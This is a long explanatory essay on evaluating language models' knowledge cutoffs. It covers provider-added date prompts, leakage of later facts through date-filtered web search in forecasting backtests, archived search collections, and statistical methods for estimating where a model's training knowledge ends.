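The date in these lines may also be wrong. The Llama 3.1 template uses July 26, 2024 unless the program running the model supplies another date. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, rstaruch asked whether Meta intended these lines. An account belonging to Meta's Llama organization said yes and added that the template uses today's date automatically unless the user overrides it, but a user who tried it in November still got July 26, 2024. A model run with that default in late 2026 would treat an event from 2025 as being in the future.

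The date gpt-oss is given depends on the software that builds its prompt. The template code in *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes* reads the date from the computer's clock, and *Chat template differs from OpenAI's. Is it expected?* includes output from OpenAI's own template with the date August 28, 2025. But *chat-prompts 0.35.2*, a software library that builds prompts for various models, has a default message for gpt-oss that always gives the date as August 6, 2025. Two people running identical weights on the same day could therefore get different answers to "What year is it?" even if neither wrote anything about dates.

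Open-weight models still have a large advantage for testing, because anyone can read the template, change it and publish the exact text the model received. But deleting the date lines may not give a purer version of the model. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without its format and recommends following it as closely as possible. If nearly every conversation in the later stages of training began with a cutoff and a date, the model may behave less typically without them. One user asked Meta whether removing the lines from Llama's prompt is known to affect performance, but the thread has no answer.

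The nearest thing to a bare model is the pretrained version, before developers turn it into a chatbot. In Meta's format, its input is a single start marker followed by the user's text. It continues whatever text it receives rather than behaving like a chatbot, so it is a poor subject for testing how a chatbot treats its users. Every practical test of a chat model includes some text besides the question, and an evaluator can reasonably ask what that text is.

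### Anthropic, Google, xAI and newer OpenAI models

Anthropic says that updates to its chat system prompts do not apply to the Claude API, so the suspension notice, the election passage and the lists of new models should not reach Claude in an API test. Results also differed between the API and Claude.ai in Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which is consistent with this statement.

But the statement covers only the chat prompts. It doesn't rule out other additions to an API request, and Anthropic does add text when a request includes tools. Anthropic documents that addition, so an evaluator can allow for it. The statement also doesn't cover what other companies add when they build Claude into their own products. Read cautiously, it rules out one known source of later facts, and an evaluator should still check for others, starting with the date.

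OpenAI's more recent guides, *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6*, don't mention an added date or cutoff, and they don't repeat the advice to leave the date out of prompts. OpenAI may have stopped adding the date, or may no longer think it worth mentioning. The omission is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI didn't document its addition to GPT-4o mini until developers complained.

In the small test from February 2026, two preview versions of Gemini 3 on Google's API used the developer's date and mentioned no conflict. This is consistent with Google adding no date of its own, but a model can also receive two dates and use the developer's without mentioning the conflict. GPT-5.2 mentioned no conflict either, and OpenAI was adding a date for at least one other model at the time. There seems to be no test even this small for xAI's API, so evaluators have no good reason to assume that it adds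 nothing.

### Should providers add text at all?

The developers who object mostly complain about losing control. They pay for access to a model and write instructions for it, then find that the provider has put other instructions first. Some of the problems they describe involve dates and cutoffs. For example, a company may use retrieval to give a model documents from 2024, while the provider's prompt says the model only knows about events up to October 2023. *TO OPENAI* reports that the cutoff line in GPT-5 makes the model refuse to use newer knowledge supplied by the developer. If this is common, the line defeats one of the main purposes of retrieval.

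The hidden date causes trouble for ordinary customers as well. In summer, midnight UTC is 5 p.m. in San Francisco, so a scheduling app that relied on the hidden date would be a day ahead every evening. The date also interferes with caching, in which providers save work by storing the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reusing it when the next request begins the same way. According to the complaint, a date near the start invalidates everyone's cache at midnight UTC. OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5 recommends putting the parts of a prompt that change at the end for this reason.

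OpenAI's argument is about the many developers who will never mention the cutoff in their prompts, and whose customers will get confident mistakes about recent events as a result. One short sentence prevents some of those mistakes with almost no downside. The employee who defended the GPT-4o mini sentence also said that OpenAI generally prefers to give API developers control, even if it includes "the power to make mistakes", and that it rarely changes their prompts. Adding the sentence is a reasonable product decision, because a small business with a customer-service bot is probably better off with it.

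Evaluators, by contrast, want to see the model's mistakes. A default prompt that improves the average app also hides the weakness a test is meant to find, and it can change between model versions. According to the developers, in 2024 GPT-4o mini got a single sentence about its cutoff, and within two years GPT-5.2 got rules on tone, length and emojis.

The objectors don't all want the same remedy. Willison asks for documentation, and says he would be much more comfortable with a hidden prompt if he knew exactly what was in it. Documentation would let evaluators report the model's full input, though their results could still change with the date. The developer with the scheduling agent wants to switch off the date or replace it, which would let an evaluator send the same input on any day. That seems the better remedy for testing, and developers who like the default could keep it. OpenAI's employee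 had said in the GPT-4o mini thread that a page listing any changes to developers' prompts would be great. About a year later, Willison was asking for official documentation of such changes in GPT-5.

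## How do search and other tools let later facts in?

An evaluator who knows every word of the prompt can still lose control of what text a model receives by giving it a search tool. Backtests usually need one, because a model that forecasts from its weights alone has no information about the months before the forecast date. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) tested four recent models on open questions from prediction markets. Without evidence, none did better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, but all four improved when given search results.

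Search engines return articles about how events turned out. If evaluators backtest a chatbot by asking it to predict, as of November 2021, whether another state will join NATO before 2024, an ordinary search today brings up Finland's accession in 2023. Evaluators therefore limit searches by date, but pages dated before the cutoff often contain later information.

### One request, from query to forecast

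On November 11, 2021, the forecasting platform Metaculus opened the question of whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) before 2024. A search-equipped model would typically handle it in a backtest like this:

1. The model writes search queries. If its training data reach past 2021, later knowledge can enter here, because the model may search for a missile that nobody abroad had heard of at the time.
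2. The software around the model adds a date limit, such as Google's "before:" operator, and sends the queries.
3. The search engine chooses and orders the pages. It uses today's ranking, and its dates for the pages may be wrong.
4. The search engine returns titles and short excerpts. It generates these now, so they can reflect later events. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, keep them from the model for this reason.
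5. The software downloads the pages. It normally gets their present versions, with all later edits and whatever the site now displays beside the text.
6. The model reads the pages and gives a probability.

The date limit acts only in the third step, and it acts on the date attached to a page, not on the page's contents.

### An audit of two date filters

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. They took 393 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2021 and 2025 and had a model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They set the cutoff date to the day each question opened. They downloaded about 73,000 pages in total, about 100 per question from each engine, although DuckDuckGo returned usable results for only 389 questions.

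Because there were so many pages, they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to grade them. The model was given the question, its true outcome, the cutoff date and the page, and it scored the most serious leak on the page from 0 to 4. A page scores 0 if it has no information from after the cutoff, or none that matters to the question. It scores 1 if the later information is on topic but doesn't help, 2 if it gives a vague hint, 3 if it supports a strong inference or settles part of the question, and 4 if it reveals the answer.

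About a third of the pages from each engine contained information from after the cutoff. Much of it was harmless, but a single page can be enough to spoil a forecast. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page that scored 3 or 4, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Later information was more common when the cutoff was older. It appeared in 46% of Google's pages for questions opened in 2021, compared with 27% for questions opened in 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change.

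El Lahib and colleagues found four main ways that later facts get past the filter. The simplest is that people update pages. For the North Korean question, Google returned a database of missile launches that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, first published in 2017 and updated through 2023.

In other cases, an old article appears on a page with newer content. The results for the same question included a 2016 article whose text contained nothing later than the cutoff, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a North Korean ICBM launch in December 2023.

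Timestamps can also be wrong. For the NATO question, one page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Such a page gets through even if the evaluator's software checks the dates again. Paleka and colleagues found a similar page, dated January 14, 2024, that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

Fourth, a page can reveal that something didn't happen by not mentioning it. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a detailed CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which listed no war. A model that trusts the timeline can infer that there wasn't one. The judge could give such a page at most a 3, because a source may have left something out.

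The judge is fairly reliable on single pages. Two people labelled 134 documents, and the judge's scores matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. When it was wrong, it was usually off by one level. Its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more heavily, was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 on F1 for detecting pages that give away the answer. F1 combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of such pages it found. These figures may be slightly too high, since the researchers used the same documents while refining the judge's instructions.

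The figures for whole questions are less reliable. With about 100 pages per question, a judge that wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200 would flag about 39% of questions by mistake, which is close to the 41% reported for Google. A check on 134 documents can't rule out an error rate that small. The judge may also have scored some pages too low, because it read only selected passages of long pages. The results when a model used the pages to forecast are stronger evidence for the audit.

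### What leaks do to a forecaster's score

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a model gives three events a 70% chance each, and only the first two happen. Its score is (0.3² + 0.3² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.22. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. If the model had found the outcomes online and answered 95%, 95% and 5%, it would score 0.0025.

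El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training cutoff. They gave the model different selections of the pages Google returned.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Weak to full leakage (2–4) | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
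| Strong to full leakage (3–4) | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Full leakage only (4) | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

The clean pages made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit of search in this experiment came from leaks. Anyone who concludes from a backtest that search improves a model's forecasts should check whether leaks explain their results too.

The median score of 0.090 is respectable and corresponds to giving the right answer a 70% chance, but a minority of confident mistakes pulled the mean up to almost 0.25. With strong leaks, the median forecast gave the right answer about an 88% chance, though the model still made some bad mistakes even when the pages contained the answer. The researchers suggest that the model did worse with only the score-4 pages because it lacked corroboration from the score-3 pages. But adding the score-2 pages made the result worse again, and with 93 questions,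 differences of 0.02 may well be due to chance.

The size of the improvement, from 0.244 to 0.108, doesn't apply to backtests in general, because the researchers chose these 93 questions for having a page that gave away the answer. As a rough guide, if leaks improved the score by 0.136 on the 41% of questions with such a page and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would be about 0.056. That would still be enough to mislead, since the best and worst agents differed by only about 0.03 when Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared agents built on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*.

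The experiment also gave the model the leaky pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. The same model served as judge and forecaster, so it may have misread a page in the same way both times. The judge also knew the outcomes, so it may have been more likely to mistake old information for new when that information pointed to the right answer. Such pages would improve a forecast even though they contained no leak.

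Tao and colleagues avoid most of these problems. In September 2026 they began saving what four commercial search services returned for open questions. After the questions had settled, they chose 60 to match the mix of topics in the full set, not because of any leak, and ran the same queries again. Three of the services can limit results to pages from before a given date. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from everything the searches returned.

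| Search results | Questions with the answer all but stated | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved while the question was open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily afterwards, with date limit | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa afterwards, with date limit | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper afterwards, with date limit | 43% | 0.194 |

A judge model produced the percentages but was not used for the Brier scores. The first row is a control that the earlier audit lacks. Results saved at the time can't contain later information, so the 10% consists mostly of false alarms and questions that were already effectively decided, such as one about a review score that had passed the threshold.

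The date filters failed in different ways. Exa's filter removes pages that it dates after the cutoff but lets through the 61% of results that have no date. Exa's results revealed the answer for 90% of questions without the date limit, and the limit did not lower that share. Serper, which returns Google's results, still included some pages that it dated after the cutoff. Tavily attaches no dates, so nobody can check its filter.

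With Exa's filtered results, Gemini would have looked like a far better forecaster than the prediction markets, whose final prices scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 settled questions (lower is better). With results saved at the time, Gemini did worse than the markets. Exa's search quality alone doesn't explain the difference, because on the full set Gemini scored about the same with saved results from Exa (0.213) as with those from Tavily (0.218).

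The 92% may be unusually high. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, and a sports site may replace a match preview with the final score within hours while keeping the preview's date. Slower-moving political questions might leak less over a few weeks. But the experiment shows that leakage can occur even with a recent cutoff, before pages have had years to change.

### Old pages chosen with hindsight

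An evaluator could, in principle, find and delete all the later information described so far. Paleka and colleagues describe a subtler bias that can remain even if every page is old and unchanged. When Google limits its results to 2018, it still ranks them with its current system, which uses information from after 2018, including which topics turned out to matter.

A search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, prominently featured a page about how the Electoral College works. That is an odd match for the date unless one knows that a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, as Congress was counting the electoral votes. (The top result was a later page with the wrong date, which is a simpler failure.) A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The top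 five results for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, included a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then an unknown 14-year-old footballer.

Tao and colleagues use a notation that makes the problem clear. Let W(t) be the web as it was at the cutoff, W(T) the web today, and S(q, W) the pages that a search engine picks from W for the query q. A forecaster at the time would have read

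S(q, W(t))

but a backtest supplies

S(q, W(T)), minus the pages dated after t.

Removing pages from the second list doesn't turn it into the first. The article about the Electoral College might have been in 400th place in 2019, where no forecaster would have seen it. Now it is near the top, and a filter that checks only its text will miss the hint given by its position.

Filtering can also introduce bias. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. A forecaster at the time would have read the wrong prediction and might have believed it. In the backtest, the filter removes the corrected article, so the model never receives the misleading evidence and seems to forecast better than it does.

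These examples don't show how much ranking bias improves a forecast. Paleka and colleagues call some of them strong hypotheses, since nobody outside Google can rerun its old ranking. The Wuhan result may instead reflect press coverage of the high-security laboratory the institute had recently opened. A comparison of two dates is more persuasive, though it is only one comparison. With results limited to before 2022, a search for "October 7" brought up articles about conflict in the Middle East, even though Hamas didn't attack Israel on that date until 2023. With the same limit, "June 18" gave mostly neutral results about the date and didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that day.

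### Saving the web in advance

The most direct way to stop pages from changing is to save them before the outcome is known. For *Bench to the Future* (2025), Wildman, Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch saved tens of thousands of web pages for each of hundreds of questions. Models search these saved pages instead of the live web, so another researcher can repeat the test a year later. The team calls this method "pastcasting" and reports results comparable to those of forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open.

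Liptay and colleagues describe the second edition, which has 1,417 questions originally asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. Each question has about 10,100 saved pages on average. Edits and related-article boxes can't add anything to these pages after the day of the crawl.

Search rankings can reflect later events even when the pages themselves are old. FutureSearch's search tool sends the query to live Google and drops every result that isn't in the saved collection. Its developers acknowledge that old pages can therefore still rank highly because later events made them prominent.

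Some evidence suggests that this does little harm. Liptay and colleagues also tested the four models without a search tool, giving them research summaries prepared from the live web for an earlier study of the same questions. If today's ranking revealed much about later events, the models should have done clearly better when they searched the saved pages themselves. Three of them scored about the same either way (Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, got 0.141 with the summaries and 0.143 with its own searches). Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with its own searches, improving from 0.153 to 0.131. Liptay and colleagues attribute this to better research by Opus, which is plausible because a hint in the ranking should have helped the other models too.

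A saved collection also has its own date, which may differ from the date in the question. One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers would declare a new nationwide strike between October 15 and December 31, 2025. In the published record of its research, Opus 4.6 read reports from October 19 and later about a strike that had begun on October 13. This doesn't give away the answer, but a person forecasting on October 15 would have known less, so comparing their forecasts would be unfair.

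Saved collections go out of date as well. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to know things about the questions that nobody knew in October 2025. Restricting search can't fix this, because the model's training data extended past the outcomes. FutureSearch therefore has to keep producing new editions. The third edition has 1,907 questions according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3* but 2,386 according to FutureSearch's leaderboard, so anyone comparing scores should check that they come from the same set.

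ForecastGym deals with the ranking problem by saving the search results as well as the text. Every two days, Tao and colleagues sent queries to the four services and recorded what each returned, so both the selection and the wording date from before the outcome. About 14,400 search requests for 150 questions cost only about $130. But a model can read only what the recorded queries found. A better researcher might have searched for something else, and it is too late to find out what the services would have returned at the time.

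Saving search results from one service also builds in that service's weaknesses. For the same question, any two of the four services returned few of the same pages. Switching between them changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four models that Tao and colleagues tested on Tavily's results.

### Simpler ranking and stricter screening

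An evaluator who didn't save anything in time can still choose a ranking method that doesn't draw on later events. Paleka and colleagues suggest TF-IDF, a formula from long before chatbots. It scores a page by how often the page uses the words in the query, giving rare words more weight. Another option is an old embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can match them by meaning. If the model's training ended before the cutoff, it cannot have learned to connect January 6 with a riot. Paleka and colleagues warn that either method may find much worse pages than a modern search engine.

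Wang, Wang and Deng used the simple approach in a test called FABench. They built an archive of about 20 million news pages that an independent project had captured before July 1, 2026, and added old versions of Wikipedia articles. They rank these mainly with BM25, a relative of TF-IDF, and calculate how rare each word is from the archive alone, because word counts from today's web can reflect later events. For example, "Wuhan" and "virology" occur together far more often on today's web than they did in 2018. All eight models they tested forecast better with this archive than without any search, so simple ranking is good enough to be useful.

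It may still hurt performance. Gemini scored 0.249 when Tao and colleagues had it search its saved results with BM25 and 0.227 when it read all of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In FABench's standard setting, up to half of the results for each search come from the live web, because the archive misses many sites. A second model, which isn't given the question or the answer, checks only whether each live page's text was public before the cutoff. It withholds the whole page if it finds later information or can't determine the timing. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more effort, it found later information in only 14 that had passed the first time. But today's search engine still selects the live pages, so these results are still subject to ranking bias, which the archive-only setting avoids.

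A filter meant to block later facts can also block legitimate earlier material if it sees the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a filter that reads both the question and the known outcome. In one case, it withheld a legitimate prediction about an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction matched the outcome. A forecaster at the time could have read that prediction, so removing it made the test harder than the real task.

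Even a good filter lets some later facts through. *OracleProto* (2026) reports a check of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter. A model flagged 137 of them (1.37%) for stating a fact from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had cleared. The rate per result is low, but an agent may look at many results for one question. If leaks were spread evenly, an agent that saw 50 results would have about a 50% chance of seeing at least one. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, though, and many of them would not reveal the answer.

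*LEAP* (2026), a paper on forecasting with language models, used a weaker check. It compared each page's timestamp with the cutoff, searched for wording that suggests hindsight, and found no leaks. But the page that mentioned Finland's accession under a 2020 date would have passed the timestamp check, so this result doesn't show that the pages were free of leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the date limit of the search engine Brave as quite reliable, but its system still checks the content of every page afterwards.

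Tests unrelated to forecasting can have the same weakness. El Lahib and colleagues note that researchers also use date limits when testing how well models check facts and summarize news timelines. A model with open web access might find a test's published questions and answers. A coding agent asked to fix an old bug might find the actual fix in the project's later history if the evaluator gave it a full copy of the project. In each case, the remedy is to give the model a fixed copy of what it may use, with anything later removed. Both possibilities follow from how such tests work, but the forecasting studies did not measure how often either occurs.

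### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Paleka and colleagues call forecasts on unresolved questions the gold standard. Before an event happens, no page can report the outcome, no ranking can reflect it, and no hidden prompt or unannounced search can reveal it. A model also can't infer anything from the fact that a question has already resolved. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), for example, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde ran a forecasting tournament on live Kickstarter crowdfunding campaigns.

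Live testing requires a long wait that backtests avoid. Models released at different times also answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. ForecastGym is a compromise. It collects evidence live and lets researchers test other models on that evidence later, provided those models were released before the questions opened.

Live tests can also leak information, but it is current information rather than later facts. Many of the questions come from prediction markets, and a model with web access may find the market's current price and copy it. A claim that the model matches human forecasters would then be circular. Tao and colleagues hide search results that show the price of the question's own market, which removes 6.5% of the results.

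Backtests will remain attractive because they are fast, but the period they can use is getting shorter as developers release models sooner after their training cutoffs. Paleka and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if companies begin to update their models' knowledge continuously.

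## How can one find where the model's own knowledge ends?

An evaluator can credit a fact to a system prompt or a search only if the weights lack it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt and training data both contained the answer about the 2024 election. To rule out the weights, the evaluator has to find roughly where the model's own knowledge ends, using as little added text as possible.

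### Why not ask the model?

The quickest method is to ask a model for its cutoff. For LLMLagBench, Pęzik and colleagues did this and compared the replies with the cutoff dates developers give and with the researchers' own estimates, based on questions about dated events.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Where scores dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
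| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | None | November 2024 | February 2023, July 2024 |

Most of these answers are too early, and gpt-oss-120b was off by almost three years. It was one of four newer models that gave September 2021 in at least one reply. That is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, so the newer models probably learned the date from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave a date that was too late, four months after its scores had collapsed.

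A model has no record of when its training ended, so any date it gives has to come from its training or its prompt. The best evidence for this concerns a similar question, what year it is now. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) put this question to OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The pretrained versions gave different years depending on the wording. Their answers averaged between 2011 and 2016, although the training text ran to the end of 2023. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the models always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. A system prompt could then change the answer to a chosen year, and it succeeded 94.6% of the time across 351 different years. A model's answer about its cutoff is probably just as easy to change.

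The developer's cutoff date is better evidence, but some developers don't publish one. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot in the sources it examined. For those models, an evaluator has to estimate the date.

### Dated questions

Evaluators usually estimate where a model's knowledge ends by testing what it knows month by month. They write questions about unpredictable events spread over several years and look for the date after which the model can no longer answer.

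Writing and checking the questions takes the most work. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. A DeepSeek model drafted about 8,400 questions, and people checked them all and kept 1,713, or about seven for each week. A suitable question asks for the name of the man a gunman killed outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The checkers rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the answer is always May 5. They also rejected a question from April 2022 about the winner of the previous year's Grand National because the answer was not new.

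The evaluator then removes as much added text as possible by using the API with an empty system prompt and no tools or, better, by running an open-weight model whose chat template anyone can read. Hidden text can still interfere. A stale cutoff apparently made GPT-5.4 disclaim facts it had learned. The evaluator's own instructions can also affect the answers. LLMLagBench tells each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. This reduces lucky guesses but may also suppress answers that the model half remembers.

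The DeepSeek model that drafted the questions also scores each answer against a reference answer, giving 0 for no match, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. Its scores agreed well with those of two people on 500 questions (Cohen's kappas of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it can still make mistakes. For example, a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he was alive as of 2025. That reply is reasonable given the model's training data, but Foreman died in March 2025, and the DeepSeek model might score the reply too generously.

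Finally, an algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) looks for abrupt changes in the scores. It divides the timeline into segments so as to minimize

Σ (cost of each segment) + β × (number of boundaries)

The cost measures how far the scores in a segment lie from their mean, and the penalty β stops the algorithm from adding a boundary for every small dip. Suppose ten questions, in date order, score 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Without a boundary, the mean is 1 and the squared distances from it add up to 8. With a boundary after the fifth question, the means are 1.8 and 0.2 and the squared distances add up to 1.6. The boundary lowers the cost by 6.4, so the algorithm adds it if β is less than 6.4.

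The method needs many questions because models answer many incorrectly even about events within their training period. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked five models about events from January 2020 to April 2024, all before the models' stated cutoffs. Using only their own knowledge, GPT-5.1 answered 78% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model's training data ended before the event. The method may not work at all for very small models. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had so little knowledge of any period that PELT found no drop.

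### Models with more than one boundary

Some models have a clear boundary. On Pęzik and colleagues' online leaderboard, which includes newer models than their paper does, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.63 for December, 0.14 for January 2025 and 0 for February. Google's stated cutoff for the model is January 2025.

GPT-5's knowledge fades more slowly. Its score fell from 1.86 for May 2024 to 0.91 for July and 0.51 for September, the last month before its stated cutoff. It still scored 0.36 for October and 0.29 for November, compared with an average of 0.07 for 2025. With about 30 questions a month, that equals four or five fully correct answers in each of those months, versus about one in a typical month of 2025. Some may be guesses, but GPT-5 may also have learned a little about those months in a later stage of training.

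The best effective cutoff for a model like GPT-5 depends on the purpose. For reliable answers, it is the summer of 2024, when the model's scores start to fall. A backtest needs a later cutoff, December 2024 at the earliest, because the model's weights must contain no trace of the outcome.

In the original study, 22 of the 35 models had more than one boundary. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at its first boundary and to 0.05 at its second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to different stages of training, for example an initial pretraining that ended in early 2023, followed by updates with less data.

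An early partial cutoff may mark the end of a training stage in some models, but many of the dates coincide. Thirteen of the 35 models have a partial cutoff in February 2023, and they come from nine companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The nine companies probably did not all end a training stage in the same month. Harder questions may be part of the explanation, since Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has no partial cutoff then, also fell from 1.61 for February to 1.11 for March before returning to 1.54 by May. The companies may also have used the same public web archives, with less text about later events. An early partial cutoff is therefore better evidence of patchy knowledge than of how a company trained its model.

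A mistaken cutoff date can lead an evaluator to misjudge where a model's answer came from. The leaderboard gives August 2025 as the developer's cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5, but the model's score fell from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.21 for March 2025 and 0 for June. If Opus 4.5 answered a question about July 2025 correctly in the chat app, the August date would suggest that it learned the answer in training, but the scores make a prompt or a search the more likely source.

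The leaderboard's questions end in October 2025, so they can't be used to find where the knowledge of a model such as Claude Opus 5 ends, since its stated cutoff is the end of May 2026. Lai and Huang's questions continue to April 2026, which is still too early. Both teams plan to add new questions, but until they do, evaluators of the newest models have to write their own.

### How many correct answers could be luck?

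Even a model that knows nothing about a period will get some answers right. Suppose an evaluator asks 40 questions about one month and the model has a 5% chance of guessing each. It should get about two right. If the guesses are independent, the probability of eight or more is

P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to 40, ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. An evaluator who saw eight correct answers could reasonably conclude that the model had some information about that month, either in its weights or in text that the evaluator had failed to remove.

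The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% chance of a correct answer per question, which an evaluator can only estimate. Lai and Huang also asked six models 1,802 questions about events after their stated cutoffs, again without giving them anything to read. GPT-5.1 got 4.6% right and GPT-4.1 mini 4.8%, both close to 5%, but DeepSeek-V3 got 1.3% and o4-mini 10.0%. With a 10% chance per question, the probability of eight or more correct answers out of 40 is about 4%, some 60 times the probability with a 5% chance.

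Some of the questions that o4-mini answered correctly required no recent knowledge. One asked how long the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria had lasted by April 2026, which a model can calculate if it knows the insurgency began in 2009. Another was about the date Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, which the company had announced years in advance. A third came from an April 2026 news event but asked what office Justin Fairfax held between 2018 and 2022, so the fact it tested was years older than the news.

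A few questions that are easy to guess can throw off the calculation. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a tennis semifinal between two named players, where a model has a 50% chance of guessing the winner. If ten of the 40 questions are like that and the other 30 keep their 5% chance, the expected number of correct answers rises from 2 to 6.5, and the model will get eight or more right about 30% of the time.

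Related questions are a problem even if each one is hard to guess. Suppose the 40 questions cover only ten stories, with four questions on each, and a model that guesses the main outcome of a story gets all four right. The expected number of correct answers is still two, but a model now needs only two lucky guesses to reach eight, which has a probability of about 9%. Elections can easily link questions in this way. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster in 2023 could have bet on one winner of the 2024 US presidential election, based every other prediction about American politics on that guess, and looked brilliant half the time.

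An evaluator can avoid both problems by using one question per story and by measuring the guess rate instead of assuming it. An open-weight model released before the events is a good control because it can only guess the answers. Models differ in how often they guess, so the control should be as similar as possible to the model under test.

### Knowledge that a model doesn't report

A low number of correct answers can also be misleading, because chat models often decline to answer questions about events after the cutoff they have learned to state, even if their weights contain the answer. Pęzik and colleagues therefore count refusals separately and describe their estimates as the earliest probable cutoff.

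Paleka and colleagues tried to get past this reluctance with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked when Joe Biden met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2023, and GPT-4o replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. They then added one sentence to the system prompt, saying that the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2023, and asked again. GPT-4o correctly answered that the two had met on November 15, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco. According to Paleka and colleagues, the meeting wasn't announced until November 8, after the stated October cutoff.

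They add that they can't confirm that GPT-4o had learned about the meeting in training. The press was already discussing a possible visit by Xi in October, and the summit's location and rough dates had been public for months, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. Its wording fits a guess fairly well, since it calls the meeting "planned" before saying that it took place.

LLMLagBench can't settle the question, because the same version of GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions about events after its apparent boundary. Its score fell from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November and 0 for December, but the low scores mainly reflect those refusals. A better test would repeat the experiment with several dozen unpredictable questions about November 2023, with and without the added sentence. It should also include questions about events that never happened, to check whether the sentence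 just makes the model more likely to invent answers.

A test that never asks for a fact avoids refusals. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave pretrained models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and measured how likely the next word was to be a past-tense verb ("was", "were") or a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the present and future verbs are more likely is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models, this estimate was off by about 10 months on average, and it was too early for eight of them. The method in *Dated Data*, which measures how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.7 years on average for the same models.

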